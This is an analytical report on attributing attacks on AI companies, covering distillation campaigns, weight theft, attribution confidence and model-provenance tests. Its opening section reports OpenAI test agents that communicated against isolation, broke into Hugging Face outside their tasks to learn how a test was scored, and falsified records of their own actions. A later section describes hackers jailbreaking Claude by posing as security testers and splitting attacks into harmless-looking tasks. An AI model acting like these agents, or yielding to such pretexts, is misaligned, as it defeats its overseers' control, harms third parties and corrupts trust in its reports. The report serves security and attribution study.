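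Two days later another alert led OpenAI to look more closely at its agents. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI computer. The computer's name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. Together with the matching credentials and account, it was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

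OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face had therefore been nearly right about the security-research tool but wrong about the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

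OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

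METR also found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Both companies had first thought they were trying to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Their written reasoning is enough to explain the attack without assuming that a foreign government was behind it.

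The investigation relied heavily on AI tools that the researchers describe as often unreliable, because the roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work were more than they could read themselves. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. In about 7 percent of the records they examined, the agents had falsified some of what they appeared to do, though always on a small scale. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published version, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was left out, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

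The method of the break-in was fairly ordinary. Hugging Face says AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" because they process data sets from strangers, but a bank that opens documents uploaded by customers runs a similar risk. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the path "familiar" and says its existing rules watch for such behaviour. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but the steps it describes are common.

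The intrusion differed from an ordinary one in its purpose, because the AI agents wanted material that would help them pass a test, and a company outside AI, such as a furniture maker, would have had none. The agents took login details, four private collections of code and some private data. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five data sets that seemed related to such tests. It found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

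### Comparing the cases

| Case | Way in | Taken or changed | Would it make sense without AI? | Most useful records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios package at OpenAI | A poisoned software package | Probably nothing, though a signing certificate was at risk | Yes | Logs of the app-signing process and network traffic | Ordinary intrusion |
| API keys stolen by spies | A key taken from a supplier | Whatever the key opens, such as Treasury documents | Yes | Logs of what the key opened | Ordinary, unless the key opens weights, training data or an agent |
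| AI keys stolen by criminals | Stolen login details | Use of a model at someone else's expense | Yes, since criminals also resell other services | API traffic | Theft of a service, but AI-specific if the buyer distils the model |
| Hugging Face | A malicious data set, then stolen login details | Login details, code and private data | No | Both companies' logs and the agents' records | AI-specific in purpose, but not foreign |

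The two cases with the clearest links to foreign states, the Axios package and Silk Typhoon's use of stolen keys, are ordinary intrusions. The case with the clearest link to AI came from an American company. Three cases are far too few to show a general pattern, but they support treating a foreign attacker and an AI target as separate findings.

### A large intrusion need not be foreign

Before OpenAI's admission, the intrusion could easily have looked like the work of a foreign government. The intruder persisted for days, hid behind other people's computers and got deep into an important American AI company. Someone listing suspected Chinese attacks that week might well have included it. In Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the agents had run on a Chinese company's model, and predicted "an international crisis" in that case.

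Schneier also compared the break-in to the Morris worm, a program that Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. It spread out of control and disabled thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris was later convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Schneier asked why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the same law. One difference is that Morris released the worm on purpose, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test.

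OpenAI used its records to trace the break-in to its own agents within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. A smaller developer with poor records might never have realised that its agents were responsible, and the break-in would have remained attributed to an unknown, highly skilled attacker. Skill is therefore weaker evidence of state involvement than it was when only a few governments could mount an operation like this. It is still some evidence, because a foreign intelligence service with equally capable models could deliberately use hundreds of agents to attack an American laboratory.

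## Working out who did it and whether a government ordered it

OpenAI solved the Hugging Face case by finding the stolen logins among its own agents' files and admitting what had happened. A foreign government would be much less likely to come forward, so investigators usually have to work from the traces an intruder leaves. They need to find out which machines and accounts were used, which people or organisation controlled them, and which government, if any, was behind those people. They can be certain about the machines without knowing whether a government was involved.

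### Machines, people and governments

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) illustrates the problem with an invented attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her computer. The group's boss, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that something at the San Francisco site was causing him problems, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

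Investigators can subpoena Karen's internet provider for her name, then search her computer for a link to Greece. If she lived in Brazil, they might need the Brazilian government's permission. The Greek address still wouldn't prove that George was at the keyboard, because somebody could have stolen his login. Even a confession from George wouldn't establish whether a government was involved. His passport suggests China but his employer suggests Russia, and computer records don't show whether Ivan meant his complaint as a request, a hint or small talk.

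In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) expect investigators to become less certain as they move from technical questions to political ones, because the code used in a break-in rarely reveals a motive. Each step also adds uncertainty. Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure that a company controlled certain accounts, and 70 percent sure that, if it did, its government knew. The chance that both are true is 63 percent. If they also see a 50 percent chance that a government that knew had given the order, the chance of an order is about 32 percent.

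Governments can reduce these doubts by using sources that companies lack. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other organizations. Investigators started with the computer traces, then added intercepted communications, informants and overhead pictures, which they used to check suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call reasonable certainty.

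Investigators can also connect a machine to a government through one person's carelessness. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike was tracking a hacker known as "cpyy". Registration records linked the name to a man called Chen Ping, who had posted photographs in an online album, some in a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Anthropic traced some of the accounts used in the distillation campaigns to individual researchers at DeepSeek, a company, but nobody has published a similar trail from those campaigns to a government.

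### Clues and false flags

American investigators examine an intruder's techniques, malware and servers, then combine what they find with what they know about the suspect's intentions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*. When prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' control servers were active during Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warn that hackers can easily fake such a schedule, as well as the human language used in a program's text.

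Spies do fake such clues. The Cipher Brief describes the false flag, in which an attacker pretends to be someone else, as an age-old tactic that also works online. The best-known recent example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the official website, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets.

North Korea was an obvious suspect, and the malware contained forged evidence pointing to it. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program of how it was built. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a tool used by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record listed older programming tools than the ones that had produced the file, which meant somebody had copied it from the North Korean program. In 2020 American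 prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia also had a motive, since Olympic officials had banned its team from competing under the Russian flag because of doping.

The forgery would have fooled anyone who only looked for matches. Kaspersky caught it by checking whether the clue was consistent with the rest of the file. Traces are therefore still useful, but a trace that an intruder can copy in a few minutes should count for little unless it is supported by evidence that is harder to fake.

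Investigators' expectations can also mislead them. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that Shia activists in their own country had attacked the national oil company. The officials might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if they had found no evidence linking the activists to Iran. An American investigator who expects the Chinese government to be directing every Chinese company could make the same mistake.

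### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines the terms American intelligence analysts use to express likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent.

An analyst's confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, not how probable the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can be highly confident that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

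Analysts also confuse confidence with likelihood. According to a National Intelligence University paper that the government released in 2024, ODNI's standards never defined the confidence levels, and agencies use them differently. Its example of nonsense is an analyst reporting with "low confidence" that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution did define high confidence, as requiring evidence beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative. Private companies can choose their own definitions. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, for instance, associates high confidence with few gaps and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources. A high-confidence judgment could still be wrong under any of these definitions.

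The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". On ODNI's scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government did not know. The agencies may not have been using that scale, because ODNI's rules cover intelligence analysis and they published this as security advice to companies.

Governments normally publish a judgement without the evidence for it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence, and few indicate how certain the government is. The US Intelligence Community's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) gives the usual reason, that publishing the evidence would reveal how agencies got it and make it harder to get more. This is a good reason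 for secrecy, but an agency with weak evidence could give the same one. The secrecy leaves lasting questions about how governments reached their findings, as the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out.

### What AI changes

Proxy services make it hard to tell who is using an account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address and used through American machines. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-linked laboratory's research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. An investigator who assumed the account had one user would have blamed that laboratory for everything the other customers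 did.

The content of the requests can be just as misleading. DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests to Claude from a computer technician who was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. The requests included working login details for a government database. Their content alone would have suggested that the Russian military was reaching Claude through false accounts, but the technician thought the model was DeepSeek's.

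Another difference is who holds the evidence. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of hacking many organisations. Mandiant wasn't competing with the unit, and its report was detailed enough for other companies to compare the traces with their own records. When a laboratory copies a model through an API, most of the traces are on the computers of the model's owner, which is the victim, the main witness and a competitor of the accused. The same problem arises with cyber operations, where *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on AI companies' own analyses for evidence that state-associated groups use AI.

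Anthropic could be right even though it competes with Alibaba, and it would risk a lawsuit if it accused such a large company without good evidence. But readers can't assume that Anthropic would publish evidence against its own accusation.

The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI has made attackers' skill a weaker clue to who they are than it was at the time of Stuxnet. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used four or five software flaws that nobody else knew about, and its makers needed centrifuges of the same kind to test it on. Rid and Buchanan say few governments, and probably no one else, could have done that. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It found that an activist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier,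 each campaign would have needed many skilled people.

This argument is convincing for skills that consist of writing and running software, but AI can't supply physical equipment such as a centrifuge. Equipment and inside knowledge that are hard to obtain still narrow the list of suspects. AI also doesn't stop attackers from making careless mistakes. One of the criminals, a French speaker who used the name "frkoo", exposed the address of one of his own servers.

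AI makes attribution easier in one respect, because the company that runs a model can read what the intruder asked it to do. Anthropic could see that Zhipu's staff switched from Claude Fable 5 to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Investigators of ordinary break-ins seldom get such direct evidence of a suspect's reasoning. This evidence would not be available if the intruder ran an open-weight model on private machines.

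### The Claude espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, although Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

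The report describes the hackers as Chinese and state-sponsored but doesn't explain how Anthropic reached either conclusion. In a shorter post, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

Some details in the report suggest espionage. The targets included government agencies, technology companies and chemical manufacturers in several countries, a mix more typical of spying than of crime. The hackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams after the first break-ins. That suggests a large organisation, though criminals also sell access to one another.

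The scale of the campaign is much weaker evidence. The hackers used mostly free, widely available tools, and Anthropic explains that AI let them work on a scale normally associated with states. It says groups with less experience and money could now do the same. If such groups could have run the campaign, its size can't show that a government did.

Security specialists complained that Anthropic's report gave them nothing to check. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations couldn't tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. It contrasts this with a recent warning about Chinese spying from CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant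 who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator who was alarmed by the report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competes with Anthropic.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic about the campaign's importance. Experts told CyberScoop that attacks like this still need skilled people, and that the hackers might have wanted to send a message by showing what was possible. That motive would help explain why a spy would choose an American company's model, where the company could watch. Neither argument helps much to identify the hackers.

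The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". This is weaker than Anthropic's attribution because it adds "likely" and because a "nexus" with China doesn't have to mean state sponsorship.

Anthropic had some reason to withhold details. It said it had notified affected organisations and the authorities, and publishing everything could have shown the hackers how it caught them. Fingerprints of the hackers' free tools would have been little use, since honest security testers use the same tools. But Anthropic could have listed the internet addresses involved, or at least said what kind of evidence linked the hackers to China and what kind linked them to its government. Readers could then have judged whether "high confidence" rested on an intercepted name or on the choice of targets.

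Publishing an accusation can also produce new evidence. After Mandiant's 2013 report, the activity it had exposed stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for several months. This suggests that the accusation reached the people responsible.

Anthropic gave outsiders more to check in a Russian case in September 2026. It said its findings were consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. It gave one operator's online name, listed the malware, and noted that Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi two months earlier. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about what happened on Claude, but they can compare the rest with other people's records.

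### Four explanations for the Alibaba campaign

ODNI requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives to their main explanation, and Anthropic's case against Alibaba has several. Alibaba could have acted alone, with Beijing's knowledge, or on Beijing's orders. A reseller could also have run the accounts for multiple clients, leading Anthropic to mistake their combined traffic for one company's campaign.

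| Evidence | Alibaba alone | Beijing knew | Beijing ordered it | Reseller with several clients | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of false accounts, replaced after bans | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Nothing |
| A fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning | Expected | Expected | Expected | Unlikely, unless the reseller collects transcripts to sell | A distiller from ordinary customers |
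| Claude's help in building Alibaba's own training systems | Expected | Expected | Expected | Surprising | Alibaba from a reseller |
| Requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the same accounts | Possible | Possible | Possible | Expected | One company's accounts from a shared service |
| A focus on coding and on agents | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible | Very little |
| The security ministry's June warning about proxies | Possible | Expected | Slightly surprising | Possible | Knowledge from ignorance, but only weakly |
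| A ministry's written instruction to copy Claude (none is public) | Would rule it out | Would rule out mere knowledge | Expected | Would rule it out as the whole story | An order from everything else |

The shared accounts suggest that a reseller supplied at least some of the access. Alibaba could still have been distilling as a client of that reseller. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated Alibaba's requests from those of other clients. If it attributed every request in an account to the main user, its count of 151 million exchanges is too high.

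The best evidence reveals little about Beijing's role, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 percent chance that Alibaba acted alone, 40 percent that Beijing knew, 10 percent that Beijing ordered the campaign and 10 percent that a reseller explains everything. The analyst then learns that the accounts helped to build Alibaba's training systems, and judges this 20 times less likely under the reseller explanation than under any of the others. The chance of the reseller explanation falls to about half a percent. The chances that Alibaba acted alone and that Beijing knew each rise to 44 percent. The chance that Beijing ordered the campaign rises only to 11 percent, still a quarter of the chance that Alibaba acted alone.

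So Anthropic could be almost certain that Alibaba was responsible without learning anything about who gave the order. What the campaign targeted doesn't help much either. Rid and Buchanan say that thefts of product designs often point to business competitors, and thefts of political or military plans to intelligence agencies. Coding skills are useful to a company that sells AI models, but a government that wants a strong AI industry would also want its companies to have them.

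### From tolerating to ordering

A government can be involved in many ways between complete ignorance and running the operation itself.

| Government's role | What it would mean for a distillation campaign |
|---|---|
| Tries to stop it | Bans the false accounts but fails to enforce the ban |
| Tolerates it | Knows what a company is doing and does nothing |
| Encourages it | Praises or pays for results without asking how the company gets them |
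| Supports it | Supplies money, computers or stolen logins for the purpose |
| Directs it | Tells a company to copy a particular model |
| Carries it out | Has its own officers run the accounts |

The public evidence best supports the view that the Chinese government tolerated the copying of Claude and, to some extent, encouraged distillation in general. Chinese policy papers promote the technique, and the security ministry knew about the proxies. No published evidence shows that the government told a company to copy Claude.

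Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Knowing about their acts isn't enough to make it responsible, although it may have a duty to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other countries. Governments disagree about how far that duty applies online.

Even well-resourced investigators can identify hackers before they can establish what the hackers' government told them to do. For example, the law review article *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* reports that, in the case of the 2016 American election, intelligence officials at first lacked specific evidence that the Russian government had directed the hackers to pass their material to WikiLeaks.

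Governments sometimes use private hackers to hide their own part in an attack. But *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that the usual technical methods can lead investigators to blame a state for an attack it didn't sponsor, and proposes checking whether the state had good reasons to delegate the job. Beijing would have some reason to delegate distillation, since it could deny involvement, but little need to, because Chinese companies already have strong commercial reasons to copy American models.

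### What Chinese law and party control imply

People who think Beijing is behind the copying often cite China's National Intelligence Law, which since 2017 has required all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its rules call for one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In 2023 a state fund took a 1 percent stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such stakes can come with a board seat.

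Under these rules, the Chinese government could order a company to copy a model, and the company would find it very hard to refuse. But the rules aren't evidence that the government has given such an order. American law also lets intelligence agencies compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, and that doesn't mean the NSA runs Google. The comparison is limited, because an American company has some hope of defeating an order in court, while a Chinese company has very little.

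Chinese companies sometimes do things that their government dislikes. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York although regulators had urged it to wait, and they later punished it with a fine of about $1.2 billion. The party had power over Didi but hadn't directed the sale. DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have acted on their own when they passed police and military users' data to an American company.

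The intelligence law matters more for what happens after the copying. Even if Alibaba distilled Claude only for its own profit, a Chinese agency could demand the resulting model or any transcripts Alibaba had kept. American officials therefore have good reason to worry about copying by Chinese companies, whether or not Beijing was involved. But the state's power to take what a company has copied doesn't show that the state ordered the copying.

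## What evidence would show an attack, and who could produce it

A Chinese ministry's written order to copy Claude would show who was behind the distillation, but no ministry is likely to publish one. Investigators could more easily get evidence from server logs, training records and the models themselves. Such evidence is strong if it is likely to appear after an attack and unlikely to appear otherwise. By that test, a break-in at an AI company is weak evidence that someone stole model weights.

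### Findings for and against each kind of attack

| Alleged attack | Strong support | Only consistent with it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through an API | A hidden mark from the original's answers in a rival's model, or the same accounts and payment details in several companies' records | Heavy traffic through proxy services, or a rival model that calls itself Claude | Dated records showing that the rival finished training before the requests began |
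| Theft of weights | The same model running abroad, matched by its behaviour, or an indictment with server logs and the stolen files as exhibits | A break-in at the laboratory, or a rival's sudden improvement | Complete logs that account for every copy of the weights |
| Tampering | A trigger found in a model and traced to the documents that taught it | A model that writes insecure code or repeats propaganda | The same fault in a model trained without the suspect documents |
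| Disruption | An intruder's commands in the logs just before the failure, or the wreckage of a drone | An outage at a tense moment | A faulty update that causes the same failure on a test machine |

Commentators often cite evidence that is consistent with an attack but doesn't prove one. In December 2024, for example, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But people had already pasted many ChatGPT conversations into web pages, so a developer who only collected text from the web could have got the same result.

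An indictment's value as evidence depends on its exhibits and on whether anyone can challenge them. A jury heard both sides in Leon Ding's case. Prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, but the officers have never stood trial, so no defence lawyer has challenged the evidence about their servers.

Matching traces from several companies are persuasive only if the companies found them separately. Suppose each of three companies has a 5 percent chance of blaming the wrong customer. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in one of every 8,000 cases. If their mistakes all come from the same faulty entries in a shared list of addresses, all three will be wrong in 5 percent of cases.

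A developer that found a backdoor trigger in its model could trace the backdoor by testing the copies it saved during training. If the backdoor is missing from Tuesday's copy but present in Wednesday's, the developer can search the text used for training in between. It could then retrain from Tuesday's copy without the suspect documents and see whether the backdoor still appears. This would show which documents were responsible, but not whether their author worked for a government.

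### Matching a suspect model to the original

If investigators seize a suspect model's files, they can compare its weights with the original's. Usually they can only send the model questions, and they can't do even that if a spy agency runs a stolen model inside its own building.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a test that needs only questions and answers. It resembles the way a teacher checks for cheating in an exam. Two pupils with the same right answers may both have studied, but two with the same odd mistakes probably copied. The test has three steps:

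1. Give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and discard those that it gets right.
2. Pick 40 of the rest on which it strongly prefers one wrong answer, whatever order the options come in, and on which an unrelated model seldom gives that answer.
3. Put those 40 questions to the suspect and count how often it makes the same mistakes.

In one illustration, a model derived from the original gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched the original on 10, as we would expect from guessing among four options.

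The researchers tried this on 770 pairs of models, including 98 related pairs. With the threshold set to wrongly match 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8 percent of the related ones. Four earlier methods found between 7 and 19 percent.

These error rates depend heavily on the conditions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one of the earlier methods and reported that more than 90 percent of the method's matches were correct and that it found 80 percent of the related pairs. In the later comparison, the same method found only 19.4 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older methods are sensitive to prompt format.

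Even a 1 percent false-match rate is too high for a general search, though the test is much more useful for checking a model already under suspicion. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, five of which derive from a stolen one. The test would find about four of the five, but it would also wrongly match about ten others, so most of the matches would be false. If other evidence had already shown a 50 percent chance that a particular model derived from the stolen one, a match would raise that to about 99 percent.

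The models in the experiment were also far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to fool the test. A thief who knew the method could train the stolen model to answer such questions differently. Zhang and colleagues say nobody should accuse a developer based on this test alone.

A developer that recorded the order of its model's training text can run a much more exact test. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to check whether a suspect model carries traces of the original model's training order. Developers usually shuffle training text at random, so an independently trained model would not reflect that order, even if it was trained on the same documents.

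The team tested more than 40 models made by further training an original model. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong result from an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. At that threshold, testing a million unrelated models would probably produce no false matches. But the original's owner must have kept a record of the order in which it was trained on its data, and would probably have to show that record to a court. The tester must also be able to measure or estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to each piece of text.

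Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. So a model's general resemblance to Claude is poor evidence that someone stole Claude.

### Detecting distillation in a finished model

A distilled model doesn't contain the original's weights, so investigators have to look for the influence of its answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this by comparing a suspect with an earlier version of itself. They measure how surprising each version finds a possible teacher's text, then calculate:

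score = surprise of the earlier version − surprise of the suspect

Suppose Claude's answers have an average surprisal of 1.9 per token under the earlier version and 1.4 under the suspect model. Claude's score is the difference, 0.5. If GPT's score is 0.1, Claude is the more likely teacher. Without the earlier version, the tester might pick whichever teacher writes the most predictable text.

The team distilled 24 small models, kept the 19 that improved, and used the test to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. It picked the right one every time. Investigating the Chinese campaigns would be harder, because each student in the study had only one teacher, while American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling 12 models. The test also needs the suspect model's probabilities for each token, which investigators can calculate for an open-weight model but often can't get from a closed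 one. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which would benefit from a reliable test.

A company can make detection easier by marking its model's answers in advance. The model slightly favours certain words in a pattern that only the company knows how to check. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three such watermarks and found that all carried over to models trained on the marked text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that the mark also carried over when a thief stole a marked model and used it to train a different one, but false alarms ran slightly above the intended 1 percent. Rawat and colleagues warn that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

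None of these tests shows how a developer got the answers. If Claude's watermark turned up in a SenseTime model, SenseTime might have queried Claude through false accounts or bought old conversations from a data vendor. Anthropic would need its own account records to tell which.

### What silence shows

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights. The less likely we would be to hear about such a theft, the less that should reassure us.

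If we start by assuming a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model in the past few years, a theft would have happened in 200 of 1,000 possible histories of that period.

Suppose first that a theft would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now. Of the 200 histories with a theft, 60 would include a public report, and we can rule those out. That leaves 140 with a secret theft and 800 with none. The chance of a theft is now 140 out of 940, or about 15 percent.

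If 80 percent of thefts would be public by now, only 40 of the 200 would still be secret. The chance that a theft happened would then fall to 40 out of 840, or about 5 percent.

| Starting chance of a theft | If 30% would be public by now | If 80% would be public by now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out false reports of theft. But it shows that a lack of reports should always make a theft seem at least a little less likely, unless a theft could never become public. It also shows why reasonable people can disagree. Someone who starts at 60 percent and thinks thefts usually stay secret will still consider a theft slightly more likely than not.

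Both assumptions about publicity could be right, but for thefts of different ages. If a secret theft has a 30 percent chance of becoming public each year, it has an 83 percent chance of becoming public within five years. The lack of public reports is therefore stronger evidence that no theft happened in 2022 than that none happened last summer.

Past intrusions could help us replace the invented numbers. Mandiant found that the Chinese army unit it exposed in 2013 had stayed in its victims' networks for almost a year on average, and for nearly five years in one case. SolarWinds sent out the backdoored update in March 2020, and the public learned of the backdoor that December. OpenAI found out about the break-in at its staff forum within months, but the public didn't find out for more than a year. A good estimate would need to include both the time before the victim notices and the time before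 anyone else hears about it.

Records of past cases make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. The theft of model weights may also stay secret longer than the theft of product designs, since a spy agency can use the weights without selling anything that a customer could examine.

Other kinds of attack differ in how likely they are to become public. A drone strike on a large American data centre would almost certainly be public within a day, so the absence of reports is very good evidence that there hasn't been one. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of backdoors that nobody has triggered.

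### Who holds the evidence and why they might share it

The developer holds most of the evidence of copying, theft and tampering, but has less reason to report theft than distillation. Its staff could reveal what the company doesn't, although they would risk their jobs.

Cloud providers can see that a customer's machine sent a terabyte to an unfamiliar address, but they may not know what the files contained. They also promise their customers privacy. A provider in another country might unknowingly be renting out the chips that run a stolen model.

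Intelligence agencies are the most likely to learn what a foreign government ordered or received, but they seldom publish such evidence because they fear losing their sources. An agency can still warn the victim privately, so a laboratory may know about a theft that neither it nor the government wants to discuss.

Companies share more when the law protects them from the consequences. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange technical details of threats with one another and with the government. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to CyberEyeQ Newsletter. Associations of infrastructure companies have asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If it lapses, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise against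 sharing. Even if Congress renews it, the law will still be better suited to sharing information about malware than about distillation.

The White House called for an AI information-sharing centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In its cybersecurity plan of April 2026, OpenAI still asked for a hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threat information in real time, TechInformed reports. In the meantime, large American developers have agreed to share some threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An information-sharing centre could show that several companies had seen the same intruder, but it might not tell the public, because members share more freely when they expect confidentiality.

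### What the rules would bring to light

The main American rule on reporting cyber incidents is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to complete the rule implementing the law. The rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

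The rule would require covered organisations to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal covered larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have applied to the biggest AI developers. But Mascellino notes that many commenters wanted a narrower scope. The reports would go to CISA, and the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

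CISA's voluntary reporting form for companies now uses the terms of the ATT&CK catalogue to describe an intruder's actions, which should help CISA notice when the same hackers have attacked two victims. This is more useful for thefts of model weights by ordinary hacking than for poisoned training data, which ATLAS describes better.

Separate federal rules would require contractors that hold certain sensitive government information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). An AI company that sells to the government might therefore have to report the loss of an agency's documents but not the loss of its own model.

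Other rules differ mainly in who has to report and who gets to read the report:

| Rule | What it would bring to light | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Securities disclosure, in force since December 2023 | An incident that matters to a listed company's investors, in public, within four business days of the company deciding that it matters | Incidents at private companies, and those that the attorney general asks to delay for national security |
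| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, reported to the state's emergency office | A quiet theft that hasn't hurt anyone |
| New York's frontier AI law, due in January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, reported to the state within 72 hours | Probably the same quiet theft |
| European Union code for general-purpose AI | A serious security breach, including the theft of weights, reported to the EU's AI Office within five days | Companies that haven't signed, and anything the office keeps confidential |
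| White House accord | Failures in safety controls, reported to a committee of the company's board | Anything the auditor doesn't examine or the board doesn't publish |

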